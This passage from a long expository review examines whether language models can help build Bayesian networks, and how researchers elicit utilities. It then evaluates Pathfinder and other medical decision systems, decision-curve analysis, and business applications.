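| Child | 25 | 21.6 | 18.4 | 20 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 33 | 54 |
| Alarm | 46 | 41.8 | 14.2 | 50 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 72 |

Both language models reproduced the small Asia network perfectly but did worse than an empty graph on Hailfinder, a weather network. The algorithm did no better with so few cases. Combining a language model with data often helped. Errors on the Alarm network fell to 35.4 when a language model chose among changes that the data supported, although Gemini alone had done much better.

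The perfect score on Asia may come from memorisation, because the network has appeared in textbooks and papers since 1988. Zhang and colleagues argue against this, noting that o3 made more errors on the larger networks when it was given only the variables' names. But it still reproduced Asia perfectly from the names alone. On a recent Covid network, which is less likely to have been in its training data, o3 made 45 errors and the algorithm made about 33.

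Results also varied by network in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), where a language model did better than a simulated expert by most measures on three networks and worse on two.

Language models may be more useful for criticising a graph. Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, studied a dataset on sleep and health. A statistical method produced a graph in which occupation influenced age and gender. The researchers then had one language model propose links and another check them. The second model accepted 10 of the 12 links and suggested confounders missing from the data, including depression and income. The main evidence for the resulting network is that its predictions were less uncertain than those of the alternatives, which does not show that they were more accurate.

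Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of language models as a source of probabilities, in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They took 80 published networks, kept the graphs and asked language models to fill in the probability tables. Most models came closer to the published probabilities than a table that gives every state the same probability. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than non-reasoning models from the same companies.

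Using the formula above to count the model's answers as extra cases worked even better. Three cases of data combined with GPT-4o's answers were more accurate than 30 cases alone, though 10,000 cases were more accurate without GPT-4o's answers. On nine classification tasks with only ten training cases, adding GPT-4o's answers raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

Beating equal probabilities is a low standard for a medical or engineering decision, and Nafar and colleagues recommend treating the models' answers only as initial estimates in such settings. The published networks may also have been in the models' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model when the true probabilities were near 0 or 1 and the least accurate when they were evenly spread, which suggests overconfidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026)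 reports a similar fault in GPT-4o and Claude. Their probabilities moved in the right direction, but their estimates of the strength of the evidence were so extreme that the posteriors were near certainty.

Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, replaced a customer survey with a language model to predict who would consult a practitioner of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, about diabetes. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 100 fictional Indian patients and answered as each of them. The model supplied all 99 probabilities in two hours for about $6. The resulting network agreed with seven of eleven expectations from psychological theory, and the researchers used it to recommend where a clinic should spend money. But nobody compared the answers with those of real patients. The agreement with theory is also weak evidence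 of the network's accuracy, since Gemini's training data probably included those theories.

These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. They compared graphs, probabilities or classifications, but did not check whether the errors would change a recommended decision.

### Measuring how good an outcome is

Utilities describe what someone wants, so they can't be checked against data such as patient records. In medicine, the method closest to the theory is the *standard gamble*. An interviewer asks a patient to choose between living with a condition for certain and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the patient is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.9, the condition has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

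Many people find it hard to think about small risks of death, so researchers in the 1970s introduced the *time trade-off*. The patient compares ten years with the condition to a shorter time in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good, the condition gets a score of 8 / 10 = 0.8. This question involves no uncertainty, so using the answer in an expected-utility calculation requires an extra assumption.

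### Quality-adjusted life years

Analysts use such scores to calculate *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). They multiply the time spent in each state of health by the state's score and add the results. Ten years at 0.8 followed by five at 0.4 are 8 + 2 = 10 QALYs. A treatment that adds a year in full health counts the same as one that raises the quality of five years by 0.2.

QALYs are a utility only if the patient's preferences meet certain conditions. The first is that the patient is risk-neutral about length of life, so that ten years for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of five or fifteen. Utility in a given state of health h is then a straight line in the number of years t:

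u(h, t) = a(h) + b(h) × t

The second condition is that zero years is equally bad in every state, since it always means immediate death. The constant a(h) must then be the same for every state and can be set to 0, which leaves u(h, t) = b(h) × t. With full health scored as 1, b(h) is the quality score. If health changes over time, the value of a year in one state must also not depend on what comes before or after it.

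Many people do not meet the first condition. Suppose a patient's utility for t healthy years is √t, so that later years matter less, and the patient regards ten years in pain as equal to eight healthy ones. An operation would cure the pain but kills 15 percent of patients. The operation gives more expected QALYs, 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 compared with 8. But the patient's expected utility is 0.85 × √10 ≈ 2.69 with the operation and √8 ≈ 2.83 without it, so the patient should refuse.

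The same patient would accept only about an 11 percent risk of death in a standard gamble, since √8 / √10 ≈ 0.89. The two methods therefore give scores of 0.89 and 0.8, even though the patient's answers are consistent. Asking about both risk and time can show that the simple QALY formula does not fit.

### Outcomes with several attributes

Most outcomes differ in more than length and quality of life. Bielza and colleagues describe an influence diagram for treating jaundice in newborns, in which outcomes have six attributes, including the cost of care and injuries from the disease or its treatment. A complete utility function would need 5,400 numbers, and comparing every pair of outcomes would take more than 14 million questions. Analysts therefore look for independence conditions that let them assess each attribute separately, much as conditional independence splits a joint distribution into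 smaller parts.

For two attributes x and y, the simplest form is *additive*:

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y), with k₁ + k₂ = 1

Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the constants k₁ and k₂ set how much each attribute counts. This form requires *additive independence*, which means that only the chances of each attribute's levels matter, not how the levels are combined. To test it, an analyst could offer two gambles on health and wealth. The first gives an even chance of being healthy and rich or ill and poor, and the second an even chance of being healthy and poor or ill and rich. Both give the same chances of health and of wealth, so a person with an additive utility must be indifferent between them. Someone who dreads being ill and poor at once will prefer the second.

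The *multiplicative* form allows for such preferences:

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂) × u₁(x) × u₂(y)

The formula requires only *mutual utility independence*, which means that a person's choices among gambles on health do not depend on how much money they have, as long as that amount is fixed, and their choices among gambles on money do not depend on their health. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best health with the worst wealth, and k₂ is the utility of the worst health with the best wealth. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, the second gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 and the first 0.5. If both are 0, an outcome has a utility of 0 whenever either attribute is at its worst, and the formula becomes a simple product, as with QALYs.

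Even mutual utility independence can fail. For example, a patient might take more risks with health when poor. Analysts can then let the utility of health depend on wealth, or write utility as a sum of functions of overlapping groups of attributes. Some graphical methods require only preferences of the form "I prefer c to d when a and b hold". These are easier for people to state, but they only rank outcomes, which is not enough to choose among gambles.

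### How much risk to accept

For money, analysts often use a utility function with a single adjustable number:

u(x) = −exp(−x / R)

R is the *risk tolerance*, in the same units as x, and a larger R means more willingness to take risks. To estimate it, an analyst can ask the decision maker for the largest R at which they would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R. This is a close approximation, since the exact break-even loss is 0.49R.

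In the oil-drilling problem, a risk-neutral wildcatter should test and then drill unless the test shows no structure. With this strategy, the wildcatter loses 10 thousand dollars with probability 0.41, loses 80 with probability 0.20, gains 40 with probability 0.21 and gains 190 with probability 0.18. If R is 200 thousand, expected utility is

EU = −(0.41e^0.05 + 0.20e^0.4 + 0.21e^−0.2 + 0.18e^−0.95) ≈ −0.971

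The *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount with the same utility, is −200 × ln(0.971), or about 5.9 thousand dollars. Walking away is worth 0 and drilling without a test is worth −3.3, so testing is still the best choice. But the venture is now worth much less than its average profit of 22.5.

If R is 100 thousand, the same strategy is worth −6.4. Testing, then drilling only if the test shows a closed structure, is worth −2.6, and drilling without a test is worth −19.5. The wildcatter should therefore neither test nor drill, although the geology and prices have not changed.

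With this function, adding the same sum to every outcome never changes a choice, so the calculations are easy and can ignore the wildcatter's existing wealth. At R = 200, the test is worth 5.9 after its cost of 10, so the wildcatter could pay up to 15.9 for it, while a risk-neutral wildcatter should pay at most 12.5. The more cautious wildcatter would pay more here because the test makes an otherwise unacceptable gamble acceptable. But most people take bigger risks as they become richer, so the function suits decisions that are small compared with total wealth.

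### Do people have utilities to report?

Elicitation assumes that people already have preferences to find. Bielza and colleagues report that different methods can give very different results for the same person, and that people contradict themselves and need training before they can answer. Some of these differences have a rational explanation, as with the patient who valued later years less, but others do not.

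In experiments from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the first but asked a higher price to sell the second. Barbara McNeil and colleagues found in 1982 that people were more willing to choose surgery for lung cancer when the same figures were presented as chances of surviving rather than of dying, and that this affected doctors as much as patients.

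Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, an analyst who asks only one kind of question may be measuring the effect of the question. Decision analysts can accept much of this and still defend elicitation, because someone facing an unfamiliar choice has to form a preference somehow, and it seems better to do so by looking at the problem in several ways and resolving the conflicts. Bielza and colleagues recommend using several methods and working towards an answer that the person accepts. The result is more considered, but another careful interview might still have ended at a different number.

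### Whose preferences should count?

When a treatment affects only one patient, that patient's utilities are the obvious choice. A doctor who supplies them instead may recommend what the doctor would want. But some patients cannot say what they prefer. The jaundice diagram was for a baby, so doctors and parents worked out together what mattered for the child.

A public health service has to decide for many people. Patients often rate their own condition higher than healthy people do, perhaps because they have adapted to it or because healthy people imagine only the losses. Using the patients' scores makes a cure appear to gain less, but using the public's may mean relying on people who misjudge the condition. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, uses values from the general public on the grounds that the public pays. Adding up QALYs across people also assumes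 that a year of full health counts equally for everyone. That is an ethical judgement, because utility theory gives no way to compare one person's scale with another's.

In a firm, choosing a utility function is usually a matter of deciding how much risk to accept. A manager whose job depends on one project may turn down a gamble that the shareholders would take, because they own a share of many projects. Companies can avoid this by setting one risk tolerance for all departments. In 1988 Ronald Howard reported that the risk tolerances of a few large companies were about 6 percent of their annual sales.

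### Leaving the utility open

An analyst who cannot settle on a utility can calculate where the advice changes. The wildcatter's best strategy depends on risk tolerance as follows:

| Risk tolerance R (thousand dollars) | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below about 136 | Neither test nor drill |
| About 136 to 141 | Test, and drill only after a closed structure |
| Above about 141 | Test, and drill unless there is no structure |

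A wildcatter who would clearly accept an even chance of winning 200 thousand or losing 100 thousand does not need a more precise figure. One who is unsure about winning 140 thousand or losing 70 thousand is close to the point where the best strategy changes. The strategies are worth almost the same there, so choosing the wrong one loses little.

The same approach works for the patient in pain. If their utility for living ten years in pain is below 0.85 on the standard-gamble scale, they should have the operation, and otherwise not. The doctor can ask whether the patient would accept a 15 percent risk of death to be rid of the pain. That is the original decision, so the model adds little in a problem this simple. It helps more when the outcome depends on several uncertain events, which the program can reduce to one trade-off for the patient to consider.

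Six attributes allow too many trade-offs to show in a table. A program can still discard any strategy that is worse than another one under all the utilities the person considers reasonable. If several strategies remain, the person has to choose among them or answer more questions.

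## What has the approach done for medical decisions?

Henrion and colleagues distinguish three tasks that a medical program can help with: finding the most probable causes of a patient's symptoms, choosing which further tests are worth their cost, and choosing a treatment. The first task needs only probabilities, but the other two also need utilities. Many medical Bayesian networks only diagnose, but Pathfinder, the program for lymph-node diseases that Heckerman built with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani and others, went further. Its construction and testing are unusually well documented.

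### A second opinion on lymph nodes

When a doctor suspects that a disease has reached a patient's lymph nodes, a pathologist examines a sample under a microscope to identify the disease, and the doctor chooses treatment based on that diagnosis. More than 60 diseases can affect a lymph node, and a pathologist can look for about 100 features. Most pathologists do not specialise in lymph nodes, and Heckerman cites studies in which nonspecialists disagreed with experts in as many as half of cases. Mistakes can be fatal, as with Hodgkin's disease, which has a 90 percent chance of cure with prompt treatment. If the pathologist mistakes it for a viral infection, that chance will have dropped below 20 percent by the time the patient returns with serious symptoms.

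Pathfinder starts with the prior probability of each disease and updates it as the pathologist reports features. In one demonstration, the pathologist reports that follicles (round clusters of cells) fill over 90 percent of the tissue, lie back to back and show a marked polarity. The pathologist then asks what to look at next, and the program ranks the remaining features by their value of information minus the cost of observing them, which includes money, delay and tedium. Monocytoid cells, a kind of white blood cell, rank first. When the pathologist reports that these cells are prominent, only the early phase of AIDS remains possible.

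More often, several diseases are still possible at the end. Pathfinder could then name the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, but Heckerman did not let it do so, because the best diagnosis depended somewhat on preferences that differ between patients. The choice of the next feature did not depend on those preferences, so Pathfinder used the utilities to choose its questions and left the final decision to people.

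### Building a network of 75,000 probabilities

The first Pathfinder, begun in 1983, used rules and could not handle uncertainty. Later versions used naive Bayes. In early tests of these versions, the program ruled out the correct disease in over 10 percent of cases because Nathwani had given a probability of zero to a feature that was only unlikely. Nathwani also found it easier to assess one feature for every disease than every feature for one disease, so the two of them redid the whole table one feature at a time.

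In 1986 they tried to add arrows between dependent features and failed, because Nathwani could not judge the dependencies across so many diseases at once. Heckerman therefore invented the *similarity network*, which splits the task into comparisons of two diseases:

1. The expert draws a graph of the diseases, linking those that a pathologist might confuse, until some path connects every disease to every other.
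2. For each link, the expert draws a small network for telling those two diseases apart, as if no others existed.
3. A program combines the small networks into one large network.

For example, Nathwani needed only four features to distinguish two types of Hodgkin's disease, and all four were counts of particular cells. Most of the small networks were about this size. But the proof that the combined network agrees with the expert's judgements holds only if no probability is zero, and some features of lymph nodes rule diseases out. Nathwani therefore had to check the combined network directly, and called the process "quite painful".

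A second invention, the *partition*, reduced the number of probabilities. For each feature, the expert groups the diseases in which it is equally likely. One unusual change in the follicles needed only five groups, so Nathwani gave five sets of probabilities instead of 63. Partitions also made the probabilities more consistent. The amount of dead tissue, for example, depends on how aggressive a disease is. When Nathwani assessed each disease separately, he gave equally aggressive diseases slightly different probabilities, and the program treated these accidental differences as evidence.

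| | Naive Bayes version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Hours to define the structure | 8 | 43 |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to assess them | 35–40 | 39 |

The network version has over four times as many probabilities but took no longer to assess. Nathwani gave about 350 probabilities an hour, roughly twice the rate of the oncologists who used a printed scale for the oesophagus network. The larger model was slower to update, however. Most updates took less than a second, but the program needed almost 20 minutes for a few features because they belonged to a large group of dependent features.

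### The harm of a wrong diagnosis

Pathfinder's utilities measure how bad it is to have one disease and be diagnosed with another. With 60 diseases, there are 3,600 combinations. Nathwani reduced this to 1,296 by grouping diseases that have the same treatment and outlook. Building most of the remaining utilities from parts, such as the harm of delaying a treatment or of having it unnecessarily, removed over 80 percent of the direct assessments. The utility model still took about 60 hours, longer than the probabilities took.

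The scale had to cover both an unnecessary course of antibiotics and an untreated cancer. For serious outcomes, Heckerman asked what risk of immediate, painless death Nathwani would accept to be rid of the disease and the wrong diagnosis. For minor outcomes, a question about money was easier to answer. Nathwani's answers implied a price of about $20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. At that price, someone who would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics rates them as equivalent to 5 micromorts.

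This conversion, from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, works only for small risks. A person might accept $1,000 to run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but that doesn't mean they would agree to be killed for $10 million.

An expert's preferences can also differ from a patient's. Pathologists like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment because it helps research, and they worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. Heckerman asked Nathwani to ignore these concerns and imagine being the patient. The result is still one doctor's guess about what it would be like to have each of 60 diseases.

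### Was the larger model better?

Heckerman compared the naive Bayes and network versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. The procedure resembled Heckerman's earlier test of three inference methods. A pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered the features, and Nathwani rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them.

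To measure harm, Heckerman also needed reference probabilities for each case, which are those a good reasoner would assign to the diseases given the reported features. Nathwani supplied these too. The loss is again how much worse a version's diagnosis is for the patient than the best diagnosis, judged by these probabilities.

| | Naive Bayes version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0–10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
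| Average loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |
| Same diagnosis as the reference | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |

At $20 per micromort, the difference in losses is worth about $6,000 per patient. Heckerman valued the two builders' time at $400 an hour, so the extra 40 hours of work on the network would pay for themselves after three patients, or after seven if the cost of the utility model is included.

The ratings and losses measure different things. In one case, Nathwani rated the naive Bayes version only 1 out of 10, but its diagnosis was as good for the patient as the reference diagnosis. In another, he rated it 8.5, but its diagnosis resulted in a loss of 3,269 micromorts.

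Heckerman also examined the 12 cases in which the network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. Modelling the dependencies helped in eight of them, but the pathologist had reported features that depended on one another in only three of those eight. In the other five, the benefit came from asking Nathwani better questions. For example, he could judge the colour of a large cell's interior more accurately after specifying what kind of cell it was. In two cases, the improvement came from what Nathwani had learned since building the earlier version, not from the method.

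### How strong is the evidence from Pathfinder?

The difference in average losses depends on very few patients. Three cases account for 99 percent of the naive Bayes version's total loss, and one of them accounts for 63 percent. In the other 50 cases, the average loss was 2.5 micromorts for naive Bayes and 16.6 for the network. The three cases still count against naive Bayes, because a diagnostic aid should prevent rare, serious errors. But a different set of 53 patients could easily have produced a much smaller difference, or none.

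A permutation test supports the same conclusion. It pools the two versions' scores, repeatedly draws two sets from the pool at random, and counts how often they differ by more than the real sets did. For the ratings, the random sets differed by more in 0.7 percent of draws, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the losses, they did so in 8 percent, which is above the conventional 5 percent threshold.

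A deeper weakness of the design is that Nathwani supplied the model's probabilities, the ratings, the reference distributions and the utilities, so the study measures how well each version reproduces one expert's judgement. That is a strange test for a normative system, whose supposed advantage is that it combines an expert's judgements better than the expert can. If the network had corrected a mistake in Nathwani's reasoning, the evaluation would have counted the correction as an error.

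Heckerman had two practical reasons for not using the patients' actual diseases as the standard. Even good probabilities sometimes favour the wrong disease and, more seriously, nonspecialists overlook or misidentify features. In a separate study that used the true disease as the standard, these mistakes were enough to hide any difference between the two versions. This limits the program's practical value, because the pathologists who most need help are also the most likely to enter the wrong features. For them, better training in reading slides might have improved diagnosis more than better probabilities did. Pathfinder could at least offer a library of over 4,000 images to help them identify features.

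The evaluation also did not compare pathologists who had Pathfinder with those who did not. Heckerman's group planned such a comparison, but the 53 cases show only that one version of the program was closer to its expert than another was. Still, the work showed that a probabilistic model of this size was practical, which most researchers in the 1970s had doubted. It also led to a commercial program, Intellipath, which pathologists used for diagnosis and training.

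### Networks that only diagnose

Two other well-known medical networks from the same period, MUNIN and QMR-DT, contained no utilities. MUNIN, developed in Denmark, interprets electrical recordings from muscles and nerves to diagnose neuromuscular disease. Hugin, the software for solving influence diagrams, grew out of that project. QMR-DT turned the knowledge base of INTERNIST-1, an older program for internal medicine, into a network that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. QMR-DT uses the noisy-OR and, unlike Pathfinder, allows a patient to have several diseases at once.

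QMR-DT only ranked diagnoses, although "DT" stands for "decision-theoretic". A doctor could combine its probabilities with a treatment threshold, as in the sore-throat example. The program itself could not determine whether a rare but treatable disease deserved more attention than a common, harmless one.

### Antibiotics in intensive care

A system for choosing antibiotics shows how much can depend on the utilities. *A probabilistic and decision-theoretic approach to the management of infectious disease* (Lucas, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2000) describes the system, which is for patients on ventilators in a Dutch hospital who may have pneumonia. About a fifth of ventilated patients develop it. Laboratory cultures take at least 48 hours to identify the bacteria, so doctors usually have to start treatment without knowing which ones are responsible. A broad-spectrum antibiotic kills many kinds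 of bacteria and is the safer choice for the patient, but it encourages resistance, which harms future patients.

The network estimates the probability that each of seven kinds of bacteria has colonised the patient's airways, based partly on how long the patient has been in hospital and on a ventilator. It then calculates the probability that a drug, or a pair of drugs, would work against all the bacteria present. The hospital had kept electronic records for six years, but its doctors seldom recorded this kind of pneumonia because it always accompanies another illness. The builders therefore had to get all the probabilities from experts, and they compared these with published figures where they could.

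The first utility function measured only how well a treatment covered the bacteria. When the developers tested it on one patient who almost certainly had pneumonia and another who almost certainly did not, the program recommended the same pair of powerful antibiotics for both. The specialists thought the combination far too broad. The problem was in the utility function rather than the probabilities. It included no penalty for killing more kinds of bacteria than necessary, so broadening a treatment could only raise its score.

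Lucas and colleagues then added a penalty for broader-spectrum antibiotics, which they grouped into five classes from very narrow to very broad, and tested the system on the records of 38 patients. A specialist who had helped design the model judged its recommendations. The first choice was still too broad for 35 patients and about right for only three. The developers then set the program to ignore any bacterium with a probability of 30 percent or less. This made the first choice about right for 32 patients, but too narrow for four. The specialist considered three of the first choices unacceptable, compared with none before the change.

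The specialist judged the advice better with the 30 percent rule, but the rule does not follow from maximising expected utility. Suppose that three kinds of bacteria each have an independent 25 percent chance of being present. The chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent, yet the rule excludes all three. It also applies the same threshold to mild and deadly bacteria. By the threshold formula, acting only above 30 percent makes sense if the benefit of covering a bacterium that is present is 7/3 times the harm of covering one that is absent. Nobody had assessed that ratio; an infectious-disease expert chose 30 percent after looking at the model's output for a number of patients.

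A decision analyst would say the rule compensates for a penalty that was too small, and that the developers should have increased the penalty instead. But the developers would then have had to decide how much risk a patient today should bear to slow future resistance, which is both an ethical and a technical question.

### Learning breast-cancer treatments from records

More recent systems have replaced some of the expert's judgement with data. *A clinical decision support system learned from data to personalize treatment recommendations* (Jiang, Wells and colleagues, 2019) describes an influence diagram for six treatments, built from the records of 6,726 breast-cancer patients in Chicago. Their program searched for combinations of features, such as whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, that changed a treatment's apparent effect. The utility was 1 if the cancer had not spread to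 distant parts of the body within five years and 0 if it had.

To test the diagram, the researchers divided the patients into five groups and used four groups at a time to produce recommendations for the fifth. They then compared patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendation with those whose treatment did not:

| Treatment | Free of distant spread: matched | Free of distant spread: did not match |
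|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Breast or chest-wall radiation | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Hormone-blocking therapy | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| HER2 inhibitors | 93.4% | 88.0% |
| Treatment before surgery | 93.1% | 83.7% |

The sixth treatment was radiation to the lymph nodes. Its published patient counts are identical to those for chemotherapy. In separate data on 1,989 tumours, 84.5 percent of patients whose chemotherapy decision matched the recommendation did not die of breast cancer within five years, compared with 78.8 percent of the others.

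These differences do not show that following the recommendations would help. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half of the patients are at high risk, and 80 percent of them stay free of distant spread. The other half are at low risk, and 96 percent of them stay free of it. Doctors recognise the high-risk patients from signs that nobody records, and give the drug only to them. A program trained on the records will classify the drug as harmful and recommend against it for everyone. The patients whose treatment "matched" this advice will do 16 percentage points better than the rest, although the drug made no difference. Testing on new patients does not reveal the error if their doctors choose treatments in the same way.

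Jiang and colleagues checked for confounders among the recorded variables, but warn that unrecorded ones, such as a doctor's overall impression of the patient, could remain. They suspect such confounding is why radiation to the lymph nodes appeared to harm most patients. The diagram also implies that chemotherapy makes the cancer more likely to spread in many patients whose lymph nodes are clear. The paper cites a study that found no benefit from chemotherapy in some of these patients, but that is a much weaker finding than harm. The search method may have contributed to this result, because it counted an interaction only if the treatment appeared to help some patients and harm others.

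The utility function was also very simple. It ignored side effects and covered only the first five years after diagnosis, though over half of breast-cancer recurrences come later. Jiang and colleagues show how to add side effects with a standard gamble. Suppose a patient would forgo chemotherapy that guaranteed success if the chance of avoiding distant spread without it were at least 0.9. For this patient, the side effects reduce utility by 0.1. If chemotherapy would raise the chance from 0.85 to 0.93, the gain of 0.08 is too small, and the patient should refuse it. Another patient with the same cancer, for whom the reduction is 0.05, should accept.

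### Comparing radiotherapy plans

A model for prostate cancer relied on published research instead of hospital records. Radiotherapy planners have to give the tumour a high dose while protecting the bladder and rectum, and usually adjust the weights on these aims by trial and error. The system in Smith, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes*, separates the possible plans from the value of their results:

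1. A search algorithm generates many plans and discards any plan that another one matches on every aim and beats on at least one.
2. For each remaining plan, a network estimates the probabilities of controlling the cancer, of its spreading, and of damage to the bladder or rectum.
3. A *Markov model* follows a group of simulated patients from one state of health to another over the rest of their lives.
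4. The program weights the time in each state by its utility and ranks the plans by quality-adjusted life expectancy.

The network's probabilities came from trials, other clinical studies and experts. In one randomised trial, signs of the cancer returned within five years in 28 percent of patients who had radiotherapy alone, 17 percent of those who also had three months of hormone treatment and 12 percent of those who had six months. Because chance determined who received the hormones, these figures are not confounded in the way the breast-cancer records are. Other parts of the model have weaker support, such as the assumption that a small area of high dose is more dangerous close to the rectum, which was made partly because doctors believe it and the rectum moves from day to day.

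Smith and colleagues report that the model's life expectancies agreed with an independent clinical study, which supports its predictions for patients as a group. But choosing between two plans for one patient requires an accurate estimate of the difference between their results, which is harder to check. A model could predict average survival correctly and still overestimate how much an extra dose to the tumour helps.

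### Is an accurate model useful?

Researchers usually judge a diagnostic model by how well it separates sick patients from healthy ones. *Decision-curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, asks whether acting on the model's predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one. It starts from a treatment threshold t and assumes that a doctor treats every patient whose predicted probability is above t. The model's *net benefit* is then

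Net benefit = (sick patients treated / all patients) − (healthy patients treated / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. When the threshold t is 0.2, the factor is 1/4, so the harm of four unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment. Multiplying the net benefit by the benefit of treating a sick person gives the average gain in expected utility compared with treating no one.

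Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are sick. A model's predictions lead to these results at three thresholds, where the last two columns give the net benefit per 1,000 patients:

| Threshold | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Using the model | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290 | 500 | 264 | 263 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 180 | 195 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 40 | 110 | −400 |

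For a safe and effective drug with a threshold of 0.05, the model adds almost no benefit over treating everyone. At a threshold of 0.2, it adds the equivalent of 70 correctly treated patients per 1,000. At a threshold of 0.5, where the best alternative without the model is to treat no one, it adds the equivalent of 110. The model's accuracy is the same in every row, so no measure of accuracy could have shown these differences.

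A *decision curve* plots a model's net benefit across the thresholds that patients or doctors might reasonably hold. If the model is better than both simple policies over the whole range, nobody has to agree on an exact threshold before using it. If it is better over only part of the range, someone has to choose a threshold, and the curve does not show which one is right. A hospital that sets a threshold because it produces a manageable number of alarms has in effect chosen a ratio of harm to benefit, whether or not anyone thinks that ratio is right.

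The method resembles Pathfinder's loss measure but uses a single threshold instead of a large table of utilities. This makes the calculation easy but limits it to a choice between two actions. The method also takes the benefit of treatment as given, so it would not have detected the confounding in the breast-cancer example. And it assumes that doctors act on the predictions, which they may not.

### From publication to the clinic

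Very few medical Bayesian networks seem to have reached routine use. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) identifies a gap between having an accurate network and having one that affects clinical practice. In *Bayesian networks in healthcare* (2021), Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues looked for the reasons. From the 3,810 articles their search found, they selected 116 published between 2012 and 2018 that described a network for supporting medical decisions. An earlier, much smaller review by members of the same team had found no network in front-line use.

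The obstacles mentioned in the 116 articles fall into six groups: poor data, clinicians' resistance to new technology, models that clinicians do not find credible, no demonstrated effect on care, inaccurate predictions, and no evidence that the model works elsewhere. Most of the articles describe the benefits a network could bring, but few mention any of these obstacles, and even fewer link one to a remedy.

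Kyrimi and colleagues describe four stages that a system should pass through. Developers build it and check it on their own data, test it on patients from other places or periods, find out whether it is useful to clinicians, and introduce it into practice. A clinician is unlikely to keep using a program that seldom changes a decision, however accurate it is. The breast-cancer diagram reached the second stage, because researchers tested its chemotherapy advice on a separate set of patients. Pathfinder's researchers used 53 cases to compare two versions of the program, but did not test its effect on pathologists' decisions.

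Pathfinder required a pathologist to enter features by hand, and nonspecialists entered some of them wrongly. Lucas and colleagues wanted to avoid manual entry by connecting their program to the hospital's electronic records, but much of the important information was in free text or missing. Clinicians worked on the design of both systems, which can help make a model credible, but their involvement is a weakness if they are also the only people who judge the result.

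The review is limited evidence of why hospitals do not use these networks. It records the obstacles developers chose to mention, and they may not know why a hospital rejected their system. It left out naive Bayes models, which include some of the earliest successes, such as de Dombal's program for abdominal pain. It also covered only academic articles, so it could have missed commercial systems. Kyrimi and colleagues note that the health company Babylon appeared to be using Bayesian networks, and that customers of Hugin may be using systems such as MUNIN without publishing about them.

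## What has the approach done for economic and business decisions?

Pathfinder's utilities took longer to assess than its probabilities. Utilities for a business decision usually take less work because most of the outcomes already have a price. Expected profit can serve as expected utility when the sums are small compared with the decision maker's wealth. For large sums, a single figure for risk tolerance is often enough to convert money into utility.

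Machines are also easier to diagnose than patients. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, a 1990 paper put online in 2013, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) point out that a mechanic usually keeps testing until the faulty part turns up. Every sequence of tests ends in the same repair, so only the cost of the tests matters. A doctor may have to act on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, so a medical model also needs a utility for each possible mistake.

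A model in dollars can easily leave out attitudes to risk and anything without a price. In Bielza and colleagues' reactor problem, the electricity company maximises expected profit, so it builds the advanced reactor after excellent test results, despite a remaining 4 percent chance of a major accident and a $10 billion loss. If the company's risk tolerance were $10 billion, it should build the conventional reactor even after excellent results, and the test would be worth nothing. By Howard's figure, risk tolerance is about 6 percent of annual sales, so a company would need sales of about $170 billion to have that much. The $10 billion also includes only the company's own loss, so harm to people who live near the reactor counts only if the company has to pay for it.

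### An orchard expert changes his mind

Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, built a rule-based system and an influence diagram, each to diagnose and treat root disorders in apple trees. Both drew on the same plant pathologist, who had advised orchardists for ten years. Henrion also used the 30-variable influence diagram to test the noisy-OR.

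The rule-based system recommended spraying whenever there was enough evidence of a fungal infection. The diagram instead began with the orchardist's costs. Henrion and the pathologist defined each level of damage by its effect on the harvest. Temporary damage meant 25 percent less fruit this year, and permanent damage meant 60 percent less this year and 15 percent less in every later year. They added other variables only if these seemed likely to affect whether to spray.

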